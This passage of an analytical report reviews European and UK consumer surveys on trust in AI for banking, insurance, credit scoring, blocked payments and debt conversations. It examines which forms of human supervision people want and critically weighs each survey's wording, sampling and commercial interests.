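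The 70% covers three quite different activities. A mistaken transfer can empty an account within seconds, whereas a customer can ignore bad advice. Someone who objects strongly to one of the three may have rejected all of them. The preference for human advisers is easier to interpret and has hardly changed. Postbank (2025) reported that 77% trusted human advice more than AI a year earlier, when 35% were open in principle to financial advice from AI.

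People who use AI are less careful with it than this distrust suggests. In the 2026 study, 60% of AI users said they rarely check the information they get, though only 36% trusted themselves to recognise manipulation by AI. One in four AI users under 40 had already followed an AI recommendation when investing money.

Bitkom's *Digital Finance & Insurance 2026* (2026) asked whether people saw the use of AI in finance "more as an opportunity or more as a risk". Opportunity won by 56% to 40%. Respondents then said whether a number of statements applied to them, and their answers were much less enthusiastic:

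- 62% were more afraid of financial fraud because of AI.
- 49% said that using AI in finance was out of the question for them.
- 30% thought an AI could explain finance to them better than a human.
- 27% wished that an AI would take over most of their financial decisions in future.
- 25% had asked an AI such as ChatGPT for advice on finance.
- 24% trusted an AI more than human advice on financial products.

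Since 56% saw AI as an opportunity and 49% ruled out using it, at least 5% of the sample must have done both, and the true overlap is probably larger. A person can approve of banks using AI to detect fraud and still not want to discuss a pension with a chatbot. Some respondents may also have meant an opportunity for the banks rather than for themselves.

Surprisingly, the 27% who would hand most of their financial decisions to AI outnumber the 24% who trust AI more than human advice. At least a few people therefore want AI to decide for them without trusting it more than an adviser, perhaps because they find managing money tedious or have no adviser. Bitkom's report uses softer wording than the survey question, describing these people as able to "imagine" leaving decisions to AI. The headline of its press release, *Ein Viertel will KI über die eigenen Finanzen entscheiden lassen* (2026),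 is closer to the question because it uses "want". The survey statement did not specify whether the customer would approve each decision or could reverse it, so people who agreed may have wanted AI to act unsupervised or only to act after asking them.

The two surveys found similar results when comparing trust in AI with trust in human advisers. About a quarter of Bitkom's respondents trust AI more than human advice on financial products, and about three-quarters of Postbank's trust personal advice more than AI. These groups are not exact opposites, because people who trust both equally fit neither description. Still, the similarity suggests that the gap between the 49% and 70% refusal rates is partly due to wording and sampling, as well as to what Germans think.

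Neither survey suggests that Germans oppose digital banking, and many people who distrust AI with their money already manage it on their phones. In Bitkom's sample, 84% bank online, 87% consider an easy-to-use app important when choosing a bank, and 55% of those with an account would not miss branches. Personal advice is important to 50%.

### Age: a sharp break around 65

Bitkom's results by age are the most detailed.

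| Answer in Germany, 2026 | Aged 16–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| AI in finance is more of an opportunity | 68% | 35% |
| AI in finance is more of a risk | 29% | 59% |
| Using AI in finance is out of the question | 42% | 62% |
| AI should take over most of my financial decisions | 31% | 19% |
| Have asked an AI for advice on finance | 34% | 22% |

Bitkom reports that approval falls with age, and most of the decline is between the two oldest groups. The share seeing an opportunity is 68% among the youngest, 65% among those aged 30 to 49, 61% among those aged 50 to 64 and 35% among the oldest. The Swiss results show a similar pattern. Among voters aged 65 and over, 53% see AI in finance as a risk and 32% as an opportunity, while the two younger groups are each split almost evenly.

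Unfamiliarity with online services seems a more likely cause than retirement itself. In Germany, 95% of people aged 50 to 64 bank online, compared with 78% of those aged 65 to 74 and 35% of those aged 75 and over. People who still fill in paper transfer slips have already declined online banking, and AI in finance is several steps beyond that.

Older people are much more likely to object to AI in principle, but about as likely as the middle-aged to have used it for financial questions. Among over-65s, 22% had asked an AI about finance, compared with 24% of people in their thirties and forties. Young people were the most likely to have done so. Each age group in the sample of 1,004 is small, so a difference of a few points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The 33-point gap between the youngest and oldest on the main question is far too large to be due to chance.

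Postbank compares respondents under 40 with those aged 40 and over. Fiedler reports that almost half of the younger group were open to AI in financial matters, well above the average. Younger customers were also more willing to talk to a bank adviser by chat or video (65% against 45%). Among the older group, 72% ruled out entering transfer details through a voice assistant. But the older group includes both people in the middle of their careers and people in their eighties. If Bitkom's figures are a guide, a good part of the difference between the two groups comes from respondents over 65.

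Even among Germans under 30, four in ten rule out using AI in finance, and seven in ten do not want it to make most of their decisions.

### Insurance: little trust in recommendations

Only 30% of Europeans would trust recommendations from AI systems when choosing insurance or pension products, while 59% had reservations, according to Insurance Business' *One in four consumers unconvinced by insurers' use of AI*. Trust fell sharply with age and was lower among women than among men. These figures come from the 2025 edition of a Eurobarometer survey that the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, conducts in all member states. For the 2023 edition, covered in EIOPA's *Consumer trends in insurance and pension services* (2024), the polling company Ipsos questioned 26,168 adults online between 19 and 27 July.

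If EIOPA used online panels again in 2025, it missed people who never go online, and trust among all adults is probably even lower.

The question is about advice on a purchase, which many Europeans still get from a person. EIOPA's *Eurobarometer 2025* (2025) found that, over the previous two years, 37% had bought insurance only in person or by telephone from an agent or broker. Another 15% had combined this with online purchases, and 24% had bought only online. For about half of consumers, an AI recommendation would therefore replace or compete with a person they had recently dealt with. For those who buy online, it would compete with a comparison website, which they are less likely to miss than a person.

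Germans are similarly doubtful that AI gives better insurance advice. In the insurance chapter of Bitkom's report, 15% agreed that an AI could give them more suitable insurance recommendations than a human, and 9% consulted an AI before taking out a policy. The chapter does not date these answers, but neighbouring charts come from a 2025 survey, so the answers may be older than Bitkom's banking results. On insurance, people aged 50 to 64, rather than the youngest group, were the most likely to expect better recommendations from AI, at 19% compared with 11% of the over-65s.

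Far more people wanted AI as a helper. Just over half (52%) would like it to assist with an insurance application, 44% to review their existing policies and suggest alternatives, 43% to answer questions about their cover, and 38% to estimate the cost of damage from photographs of an accident. Customers can want this help without believing that AI is a better judge than a broker. Wanting help with a form is consistent with the low figure for recommendations, because a form has right answers and the customer can check it before signing.

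In a 2026 customer survey by Guidewire, which sells software to insurers, 34% were comfortable with AI working out the price or policy "without human intervention", 40% were uncomfortable and 26% were neutral. The share who were comfortable had been 31% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, according to Guidewire's *The Next Frontier for AI in Insurance*, so there is no clear trend over the three years. In 2026, 26% said that nothing would make them confident in insurers' use of AI, up from 24% a year before.

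Perhaps surprisingly, about as many people accept a price set without any human involvement as would trust a mere recommendation. This must be partly because being comfortable with something demands less than trusting it. A price is also easy to check. A driver can compare it with five others in ten minutes, but may not discover that a recommended policy excludes hail until after a storm.

### Fraud: AI as a threat and as protection

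Fraud is the fear that recurs most often, and unlike the others, it is mainly about what criminals might do with AI. 62% of Germans say that AI makes them more afraid of financial fraud. Postbank gives the example of a phishing message that appears to come from the customer's bank. People with this fear have no particular reason to oppose their bank's own use of AI and may want more of it.

Research published by the online bank bunq in March 2026 found that Irish consumers wanted fraud prevention from AI in banking more than any other capability, including help with building wealth. bunq was promoting its own assistant, and few people are likely to oppose protection from fraud. The result still fits Eurobarometer's workplace survey, in which the most popular use of AI was also protective.

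Estimates of how much people distrust banks' AI should therefore exclude fear of crime. The Bankenmonitor has the same ambiguity. Four in five Swiss voters expect more crime as banking goes digital, but they don't say whether they blame the banks, the technology or the criminals. In Bitkom's survey, 62% are more afraid of fraud because of AI and 56% see AI in finance as an opportunity, so at least 18% of the sample hold both views.

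### Is finance a special case?

The Dutch comparison is the best evidence that people are more critical of AI in finance than of AI in general. The share of critics rose from 15% to 22% when people were asked specifically about AI at financial institutions. But that is a difference of only seven percentage points, and most people were neutral or undecided about AI at financial institutions.

Other comparisons are less direct. Postbank compares behaviour with opinion when it contrasts the majority who have used AI with the 70% who reject it for money matters. The same people might also reject AI for choosing a school or diagnosing a lump, even if they use it to write birthday greetings. The Swiss comparison is between AI and digitalisation within finance, so it doesn't show whether people would view AI more favourably in other fields.

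Eurobarometer surveys suggest that people are wary of AI in hiring as well as in finance. In 2024, 36% approved of software that selects job applicants and 57% disapproved. A year later, 30% said they would trust AI recommendations on insurance and pensions, while 59% had reservations. The questions differ too much for the six-point gap to be meaningful, but the balance of opinion is similar. People appear to be reluctant about AI wherever a mistake could seriously harm them, and these surveys give no reason to explain their attitudes to AI in finance separately.

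That doesn't explain why the Dutch were more negative about AI when financial institutions were involved. The reason could be higher stakes or a low opinion of banks.

### The technology, the banks or what people cannot see

In Switzerland, the age group with the most favourable view of banks is also the most worried about AI in finance. Among voters aged 65 and over, 69% have a positive view of Swiss banks, compared with 52% of those aged 40 to 64 and 42% of those aged 18 to 39. Dislike of banks is therefore unlikely to explain the older voters' worry, since if it were the main cause of scepticism about banks' AI, the youngest group should be the most worried.

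Distrust of banks may well still contribute to scepticism about AI, but gfs.bern's report has no breakdown showing whether people who distrust banks are more sceptical than others of the same age. Three-quarters of Swiss voters agree that banks put their own profit before social responsibility, and at least some of them probably suspect that banks' software is designed to do the same.

Dutch figures also suggest that distrust of financial institutions does not fully explain negative views of their AI. DNB's *Public trust in banks, insurers and pension funds remains stable* (2024) put trust in financial institutions at 53%, based on more than 2,400 households, in the same year as the AI survey. The other 47% did not express trust. Even if everyone with a negative view of the institutions' AI had come from this group, more than half of the group would not have held that view.

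People also distinguish between banks in general and their own. In the Bankenmonitor, 83% of respondents viewed their own bank positively, 30 points more than viewed Swiss banks as a whole that way, and 92% thought their own bank kept data and assets safe. *Financial knowledge and trust in financial institutions* (van der Cruijsen, de Haan and Roerink, 2019) found the same kind of difference in fourteen years of Dutch data. Questions about AI in "the financial industry" or at "financial institutions" prompt people to think of institutions in general, which they trust less than their own. A question about AI at the respondent's own bank would probably get more positive answers.

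Firms that sell banking services also report that people trust banks with AI more than they trust the alternatives, though these firms have an interest in that result. bunq says that Irish users trust AI built by a bank nearly twice as much as generic chatbots. In Solaris' *Survey* (2026), 45.4% of respondents trusted their bank more than any other institution to handle AI data. Because this compares banks with alternatives such as government bodies, people can rank their bank first without trusting it very much. Keeping data safe is also a different skill from judging a loan application fairly. Still, the results weaken the argument that a bank's name on an AI tool puts people off.

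The technology itself explains more. Swiss support was 21 points lower when the question was about AI rather than digitalisation, although both questions concerned the same industry. Three-quarters of Germans in the Postbank study thought AI too immature for finance or worried about their data. Such doubts could fade as the tools improve. They are also partly reasonable, because a fluent answer about pensions can be wrong in ways a customer cannot detect.

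The Dutch survey suggests that people are more indifferent than suspicious toward AI they cannot see. Hardly anyone knew what their bank did with AI, and the most common response was to have no view. Only 22% were negative, far fewer than one would expect if not knowing made people distrustful. Bitkom's respondents had to choose between opportunity and risk, and only 4% were undecided, so some of them must have formed their opinion on the spot.

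People can also trust a system without seeing how it works. In 2026, DNB asked Dutch households for the first time whether they trusted the payment system, and 74% said they did, compared with 62% for banks and 45% for insurers. In their comments, respondents mentioned quick payments that normally go through without trouble, as well as supervision, legislation and reliable infrastructure. Few respondents probably knew how the system clears a payment or which models screen it for fraud. Seeing payments work every day and knowing that somebody is responsible seem to have been enough. Customers don't get this daily evidence about a credit model, because most rarely encounter one and a person wrongly refused credit cannot tell that the model made a mistake.

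People who use AI more often tend to be more accepting of it. In the 2025 Guidewire survey, 73% of daily AI users were comfortable with AI setting insurance prices without human intervention, about twice the overall share. Guidewire concludes that consumers trust AI more as they experience it more. But, as with robots, people who are enthusiastic about AI are probably also more likely to use it, and using a chatbot does not mean understanding an insurer's pricing model. If experience alone produced comfort, the overall share should have kept rising as more people took up AI, but it fell from 37% in 2025 to 34% in 2026.

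## For which financial tasks do people want a person involved?

People's views of financial AI depend more on the task than on their age. For *From AI to Agentic Experience* (2026), the Dutch arm of the consultancy EY asked more than 2,000 adults in the Netherlands to rate how acceptable they found an AI assistant in each of four roles, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Role of the AI | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Baby boomers and older |
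|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Advising | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Taking action | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Generations differ by at most 0.6 points on any role, but every generation's score is at least 1.6 points lower for an AI that decides than for one that explains. The largest drop is between advising and acting. Depending on the generation, 60–80% accept an AI that explains, 9–17% accept one that acts, and 4–6% accept one that decides.

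Doubts about competence can't be the main reason people don't accept AI making financial decisions for them. In the same survey, 60% had high or very high trust that a financial AI assistant would do the right things, so more than half of the sample must trust the assistant to perform well but still not accept it deciding for them.

EY's explanation is that people distinguish between actions they can undo and actions they can't. A customer can ignore an assistant's explanation, but she has to deal with the consequences once it has sent a form or authorised a payment. The idea came partly from 32 long interviews in which people reacted to a mock-up assistant. It is plausible, but the survey didn't test it, because no question kept the task the same and varied only how easily a mistake could be corrected. EY also earns money by helping firms design such services, and its report recommends careful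 design.

### Answering questions and watching for fraud

Customers mind AI least when it explains or monitors things. In a November 2025 survey of 4,000 Germans who bank online, commissioned by Solaris, 27.9% had used AI to explain their transactions in the past year and 27.8% had used a chatbot for banking. Only 10.8% had used AI to build a portfolio of exchange-traded funds, though many of the others probably weren't building one.

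Solaris' *AI-driven financial services* reports a much higher figure for explaining transactions, 52.2%. This is the sum of the 27.9% who used outside tools such as ChatGPT and the 24.3% who used their bank's own AI, so it may double-count people who used both.

Solaris also asked which tasks people would like AI to be at least partly involved in. Monitoring suspicious transactions was the most popular, but only 44.6% chose it (*What do consumers under 40 think about AI-powered banking?*). EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026) reports a similar figure from a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries, 50% of whom believed that AI could help detect and prevent fraud.

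Germans under 40 were the least keen on AI for fraud monitoring and preferred it for customer support, though many still wanted to be able to reach a person. Solaris emphasizes that 42.7% of 18- to 29-year-olds worried about losing access to humans, but the figure for the whole sample was almost the same, at 42.5%.

### Getting a blocked payment released

Most people want a human to deal with the problem when a fraud filter stops an honest payment, but they don't expect an employee to check every card payment in the second before it goes through.

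DECTA, which sells payment systems, surveyed 1,506 consumers and analysed 159,600 app-store reviews of ten banking and payment apps, according to FF News' *AI Chatbots in Banking Apps Resolve Blocked Payments Just 11%* (2026). In DECTA's *AI in Banking Apps*, 77% of respondents had had a payment blocked, declined or paused. Of these 1,162 people, 57% first tried to reach a human through the app's chat and 12% chose the chatbot, yet 76% dealt with a chatbot at some point. For 48%, the payment never went through.

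Judging by DECTA's figures, chatbots probably solved only about 15% of the cases they handled for blocked customers. DECTA's headline figure is lower, at 11.4% of the people who dealt with a chatbot. It reports that another 50.0% had to go on to a human and 14.9% never got a real resolution. But these three figures add up to 76.3%, which is exactly the share of all blocked customers who dealt with a chatbot, so they are probably percentages of all blocked customers.

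When DECTA asked whom people trusted most to resolve a problem with a banking or payment app, 65.2% chose a human agent, 5.4% a chatbot and 19.1% neither. Past failures by chatbots may partly explain this preference, since half of the people with a blocked payment had been through it more than once. But most had also looked for a human before the chatbot had a chance to fail them this time. DECTA publishes no comparison between customers whom a chatbot had failed and customers who had never needed one, so it is unclear how much of the demand comes from bad experience.

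A chatbot without the power to release a payment can't help a customer whose payment is blocked, however well it converses, and neither can an employee without that power. Among the reviews that blamed a chatbot and described a classifiable problem, the most common problems were identity checks (17%) and declined transactions (16%). Better conversation wouldn't fix these problems, because somebody has to make or change a decision about the account.

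Negative reviews blaming chatbots rose by 55% in a year, but the apps may also have gained customers or used chatbots more. The Paypers, a trade publication, adds that chatbot providers report how many customers the bot keeps away from staff without checking whether it solved their problem, so a customer who gives up counts as a success. DECTA has an interest in publicising these problems, since it presents well-built payment systems as the remedy.

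### Advice on savings, pensions and mortgages

In EY's worldwide survey, 49% of respondents had used AI to support savings or investment decisions in the previous six months. Three-quarters of the Germans in Postbank's study trusted personal advice more than AI. These findings are compatible because a customer can consult both AI and a human adviser.

Some people want a human to judge or confirm what AI has prepared. In the Dutch interviews, a 29-year-old woman used AI to help her get a mortgage but also liked talking to someone who could "look a bit further and think along with you". A 61-year-old man felt that he always had to check whatever the software generated.

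Younger and older Dutch adults give different reasons for not using AI. When EY asked them to rank their reasons, 32% of Gen Z put fear of errors first and 30% put privacy first. Among baby boomers and older people, the most common answers were a lack of human empathy (27%) and loss of control (19%). Younger people who want to see an adviser may therefore be looking for someone to check the figures, and older people for someone who listens.

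EY also asked respondents whether a human or an AI would understand them better when their finances were complicated. About a third strongly preferred the human. Openness to AI ranged from 15% to 28% across generations. It was lowest in Gen Z, even though that generation's main worries were errors and privacy.

### Deciding on a loan

The best evidence on credit comes from the UK. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, have twice surveyed people about AI in credit scoring. The first survey (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, 2023) covered more than 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022. The second (Ada Lovelace Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, 2025) covered 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. NatCen's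 *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence* describes the second survey's panel as probability-based, which makes the sample better than those of most commercial polls. Neither institute sells financial products, but the Ada Lovelace Institute argues for stronger regulation of AI.

Only 24% had heard of this use of AI in 2024. On average, people still saw more benefit than cause for concern, but by a smaller margin than in 2022.

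Respondents then ticked as many specific benefits and concerns as they liked. Four qualities appeared in both lists, so readers can compare how many people expected AI to improve each one with how many expected AI to worsen it.

| Quality | AI would improve it | AI would worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 58% | 23% |
| Equal treatment of different groups | 44% | 16% |
| Accuracy in predicting repayment | 30% | 25% |
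| Security of personal information | 9% | 36% |

When asked to compare AI with bank staff, far more people expected it to discriminate less than expected it to discriminate more, and they were almost evenly divided on accuracy. Apart from data security, these views were fairly favorable to AI. The most common concern, held by 59%, was that AI would be less able than banking professionals to take account of individual circumstances. This was the problem for the carpenter with the broken wrist, whose bad quarter the model could only treat as a sign of a weak business.

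Almost as many, 57%, worried that bank staff would rely too heavily on the technology instead of their professional judgement. This worry is about staff who are already involved, so having an officer approve whatever the model suggests would not relieve it. Respondents also thought it would be hard to understand how decisions were reached (54%) and to know who was responsible for a mistake (48%). The list of concerns about loans didn't include a lack of human contact, so these answers don't show how many applicants also want someone sympathetic to talk to.

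*Public attitudes to data and AI*, a UK government tracker survey, found in its third wave that the public was averse to AI assessing a person's risk of failing to repay a loan. This seems to contradict the favourable balance, but the surveys used different methods. The Ada Lovelace and Turing respondents judged each use of AI separately, while the tracker's respondents had to choose between two uses at a time. The other uses included detecting cancer and identifying people in need of financial support, so credit scoring could lose most of these comparisons even if few people objected to it.

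People also care about the information that goes into a credit decision. *Public attitudes on the fair use of data and algorithms in finance* (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2020) describes an online experiment in which a UK government unit and the Behavioural Insights Team let people reward imaginary banks or move money away from them. On average, people moved twice as much money away from banks that used algorithms for loan decisions when they learned that the algorithms used social media, or data that can stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Putting a loan officer in charge wouldn't necessarily satisfy them, because the officer could use the same information.

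### Moving money

Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle some financial task, but most would not let it handle their savings. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports results from Attest, a consumer research company that surveyed 2,000 people in the UK between 22 and 30 September 2026. The last column of the table below, which is not from the survey, shows what a customer could usually do about a mistake.

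| Task for an AI assistant | Would allow it | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel unused subscriptions | 41% | Subscribe again |
| Negotiate a refund or dispute a charge | 36% | Complain in person |
| Switch to a better insurance or utilities deal | 30% | Switch back, perhaps for a fee |
| Move savings to another provider for a better rate | 17% | Move them back, unless the account is locked |
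| Decide whether to pay upfront or use credit | 12% | Repay early |
| Buy and sell investments | 10% | Trade again at the new price |

The headline figure includes anyone who would hand over at least one task. None of these tasks had majority support. The question about subscriptions specified that the assistant would cancel them "without asking each time", so customers who refused might have agreed to an assistant that asks first.

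The answers at the top and bottom of the table fit the idea that people mind mistakes they can't undo, but those in the middle fit it less well. Only 17% would let AI move their savings, which is usually easy to reverse. Far more would let it change their insurance, where they might not discover a mistake until they need to make a claim. The size of the sum may explain this better, since a savings account can hold years of income. Neither explanation accounts for why so few would let AI choose between paying now and paying later, which often concerns a small purchase. Perhaps people see borrowing as a personal choice, unlike a chore such as cancelling a forgotten subscription.

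Some of the figures may also be low because some respondents have no savings or investments to delegate. Among the most engaged AI users, 54% would let AI switch their insurance or utilities, compared with 30% of all respondents.

In Germany, 27% of Bitkom's respondents wished that AI would take over most of their financial decisions. That is a larger share than would let the AI assistant in Attest's survey handle their savings or investments. Agreeing with a general wish is easier than handing over a particular account. Attest sells consumer research to businesses and tells them that they may soon have to market to AI assistants as well as shoppers, which gives them a reason to buy more research.

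### Falling behind on payments

In autumn 2026, EOS Group, a Hamburg company that buys and collects unpaid debts, published a survey on attitudes to AI in banking. *AI proves its worth in banking* (2026) reports that 29% of respondents would rather talk to AI about sensitive money matters, but that most people who had been in payment difficulties wanted a human.

EconoTimes' *EOS Survey Finds Young Customers Value AI's Speed and Availability* (2026) reports on an online survey of 4,400 bank customers aged 18 to 65. The research firm PureSpectrum conducted it in July 2026, questioning 400 people in each of 11 European countries. Among those who had experienced payment difficulties, 80% wanted a person involved. Across the whole sample, 60% said AI communication lacked a human touch, and 8% preferred AI for discussing payment difficulties.

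The 80% and the 29% can both be right because they describe different groups. EOS reports that 30% of respondents had struggled to pay an instalment or exceeded an overdraft limit. If the 80% refers to this group, those who wanted a person make up 24% of the full sample. The 29% who would rather talk to AI could all come from the remaining 76%.

The conversations also differ in what the customer needs. "Sensitive money matters" could include overspending, a secret debt or not knowing what an interest rate is, and in many of these cases the customer only needs an answer. Someone two instalments behind needs a concession, such as a lower monthly payment, and has to deal with whoever can grant it. This would explain why the share preferring AI is 29% for sensitive matters but only 8% for payment difficulties.

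The 80% also includes people who were content to start with AI and wanted a person only afterwards. For example, a debtor might use a chatbot to work out how much she can afford each month, and then want an employee to agree to the amount. She would count towards the 80% and could easily belong to the 29% too.

The lack of a human touch doesn't always count against AI. In EY's earlier British research, which the Dutch report summarises, participants sometimes preferred AI to a human when they were embarrassed, and some saw it as a place to raise sensitive subjects without shame. The 60% and the 29% may therefore overlap, because some respondents may notice the lack of a human touch and welcome it.

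Younger customers were somewhat more willing to use AI to discuss payment difficulties. Among those aged 18 to 34, 14% preferred it for this, and 36% had struggled to pay an instalment to their bank. In the same age group, 60% valued AI's round-the-clock availability, compared with 47% of those aged 51 to 65.

EOS, a debt collector, has an interest in these answers because it would spend less staff time on calls if people were happy to talk to software. The company put the 29% in its headline, but the 80% is more useful for deciding how to treat people in arrears because it comes from customers who had been in arrears themselves.

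### Stakes, sympathy or a mistake that is hard to undo

High stakes alone don't make people reject AI. Of the eight uses in the 2024 Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, assessing cancer risk from a scan had the best balance of benefit over concern, and 86% considered it beneficial. Few financial decisions matter as much. But patients can assume that a doctor will look at the result and decide what to do, whereas Attest's assistant would move the savings itself. High stakes seem to matter most to people when nobody reviews the software's decision before it takes effect.

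The need for sympathy clearly matters outside finance. In the same survey, 82% worried that robotic care assistants would deprive patients of human interaction, and 68% worried that mental health chatbots would isolate people. Only 36% thought these chatbots were beneficial.

In finance, there is weaker evidence that people want a person for sympathy. EY asked its Dutch respondents in which of five situations they would first use an AI assistant. Depending on the generation, 62–73% chose making a complaint, 7–12% financial difficulty, 3–12% bereavement and 4–5% buying a home. Home buyers mainly need competent help with a very large sum, while sympathy should matter more to the bereaved and the indebted. Yet respondents were at least as reluctant to use AI for buying a home. The ranking is limited evidence, because people named only their first choice and a complaint is a safe place to start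 in every respect. Little is lost if the AI fails, the customer can try again, and she is annoyed rather than grieving. One 42-year-old woman told EY that when frustrated she would "much rather just get results".

The difficulty of undoing a mistake explains some of the answers, but the chance to refuse beforehand explains more. A customer can move savings back or pay off a purchase early, but the assistant has already made the choice. The same reasoning fits the Dutch scores, in which deciding ranks below acting, because an assistant that acts may be carrying out the customer's own decision rather than taking it away from her.

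This also changes who the "person involved" is. When an AI assistant works for a customer, she mostly wants to be in charge herself, and having a bank employee approve each transfer would not give her that. She never had the final say over decisions the bank's software makes about her, such as those on loans, blocked payments or missed instalments. For these, she needs an employee who can listen to information the software lacks and has the power to change the result.

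## What kind of human supervision do people want, and how much does it matter to them?

In the Netherlands, 84% of people who know the term AI agree that a human must always stay involved in its decisions. In the United Kingdom, only 22% of bank customers chose an easy way to opt out or reach a human as one of the three things most likely to make them use AI for their money. The Dutch respondents only had to agree with a statement, while the British had to choose this option over others, such as a record of accuracy or a large saving.

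### Four kinds of supervision

The Dutch figure comes from KPMG's *Nationale onderzoek AI vertrouwensmonitor 2025*. KPMG, a consultancy that also advises firms on controlling their AI, surveyed 1,013 people aged 18 to 75 in October 2025 and left out the 11% of the Dutch who didn't know the term AI. The British figure comes from *AI Consumer Research* by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. The FCA commissioned this online survey of 5,026 people with a bank account in April 2026.

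bunq's *Banks are sitting on an AI trust treasure trove* (2026) mentions human review and is part of the research in which Irish consumers put fraud prevention first. The survey company Pollfish questioned 7,000 people in February 2026, according to bunq's *Younger Brits are cashing in as AI widens the generational money gap*. CFOtech's *UK consumers trust banks over AI for financial advice* (2026) lists 1,000 each in the UK, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States, so totals for the whole sample include US respondents. On regulation, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports another result from the 2024 UK survey that also asked about credit scoring.

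| Form of supervision | What the question offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each result | A tool that acts on the customer's money but asks permission each time (FCA) | 30% would use it |
| Review on request | AI guidance with a human review process available (bunq, UK only) | 24% would then trust it |
| Human contact | An easy way to opt out or speak to a human at any point (FCA) | 22% put it in their top three |
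| Public regulation | Laws and regulation of AI (Ada Lovelace Institute) | 72% would be more comfortable with AI |
| Public regulation | Legislation that keeps AI under human control (KPMG) | 83% agreed |
| Not specified | A human who stays involved in AI's decisions (KPMG) | 84% agreed |

These percentages don't show which form people like best, because the questions with the highest figures are also the vaguest.

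The FCA's test of approval is the most concrete. Each respondent read about one financial task and three versions of an AI tool for it: one that only recommends, one that asks permission before each action, and one that acts alone within limits the customer has set.

| Task | Would use AI that recommends | Acts with permission | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
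| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| All tasks | 36% | 30% | 20% |

A third of the people who would use a tool that asks permission before acting would not use one that acts without it. Willingness falls most for insurance, by 15 points, and least for moving money, which few people wanted to hand to AI in the first place. All respondents saw the versions in the same order, so some may have rated the last one lower only because it went further than the one before. Asking permission also persuades only some of the sceptics, since 52% would not use even a tool that only makes recommendations.

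This is a human in the loop in the strict sense, but the human is the customer. None of the three versions included a bank employee.

The FCA also found that 42% named a preference for speaking to a human as a main barrier to using AI for their money, and 59% were highly concerned that they could no longer discuss their needs with a real person. However, in bunq's *One in three Irish are more honest about money with AI* (2026), 36% of respondents felt more comfortable opening up about their spending to AI than to other people.

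KPMG also asked who should supervise the responsible use of AI. Of the 80% of respondents who thought that somebody should, 71% chose regulators, 45% a ministry for digital affairs, 35% independent third parties and only 18% the organisation that uses the AI. A loan officer who checks the bank's own model belongs to the last group. The question was about supervising AI in general rather than deciding individual cases, so the result doesn't show that people object to loan officers being involved, but a bank can't cite the 80% as support for its internal controls.

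### What the headlines leave out

KPMG labels its results "human-in-the-loop", but the Dutch statement only requires a person to stay "betrokken", or involved, not to approve each result. A lender whose staff watch a dashboard could claim to meet that condition. 83% also agreed with a stricter statement, that AI must never independently take decisions on matters that directly affect their lives. Taken literally, that would stop a fraud filter from blocking a stolen card until an employee had looked at the payment, though few respondents were probably thinking of such cases.

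In its summary, the FCA infers "a clear preference for safeguards, human oversight and accountability" from the fall in willingness as the tools became more autonomous. But people who reject a tool that acts alone may just want to make the decision themselves. In the same research, 32% of people who use AI for their finances mentioned "limited utility and need for oversight". That category combines remarks about checking AI with remarks that AI isn't suitable for everything, so the share who raised oversight could be much smaller.

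bunq announced that 90% of Britons are open to AI financial advice with the right safeguards. It got this figure by subtracting the 10% who would never trust such advice from the whole sample. The two safeguards it names, explanation and human review, account for 57%. The remaining third of the sample gave answers that bunq's release doesn't describe, and they may include people who simply didn't know.

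Views on regulation are also reported too loosely. NatCen says 72% of UK adults "support laws regulating AI use", but the Ada Lovelace Institute describes the same 72% as people who would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws. The two groups probably overlap heavily, but feeling more comfortable with AI because of laws is different from demanding them.

Of these results, only bunq's 24% clearly concerns someone other than the customer checking an AI system's output. Even that question was about guidance rather than a decision such as a refused loan.

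### Can an explanation replace a reviewer?

More Britons in bunq's survey would trust AI guidance if it explained its reasoning step by step (33%) than if a human review were available (24%). With 1,000 respondents, the nine-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. bunq describes the 24% as "a further" group, which suggests that each person gave only one answer, so some of the 33% might also want a reviewer. The bank also has a reason to like this result, since its assistant can explain itself to any number of customers at little cost, while it would have to pay human reviewers.

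The preference makes sense for advice, because a customer who understands the reasons for a suggestion can review it herself and reject it. This works only if she knows enough to spot a bad reason and takes the time to check. KPMG reports that 72% of Dutch AI users regularly check the AI's answers, whereas 60% of the AI users in Postbank's German study said they rarely do.

An explanation alone helps much less with a decision. If the bank tells the carpenter that one weak quarter led to her refusal, she understands what happened but still has no loan. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that researchers have wrongly treated explanations as ends in themselves and should study them in connection with people's right to contest a decision. On this view, an explanation can't replace a review but makes it more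 useful, because the carpenter learns that her wrist matters and can send the bank the medical papers.

Explanation ranked above human review in bunq's survey, but it had no obvious lead in the FCA's, where respondents could name up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI for their money. Clear rules protecting the customer if something went wrong came first with 32%, followed by a proven record of accuracy and reliability with 30%. Being able to opt out or reach a human got 22%, practically the same as the 21% for a clear understanding of how AI makes decisions and uses their data.

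An explanation may also raise stated trust without changing what people do. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio recommended by AI, and half also saw a short rationale. When given the chance to revise their choice, 81% did. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. The rationale had no detectable effect on how closely people followed the advice.

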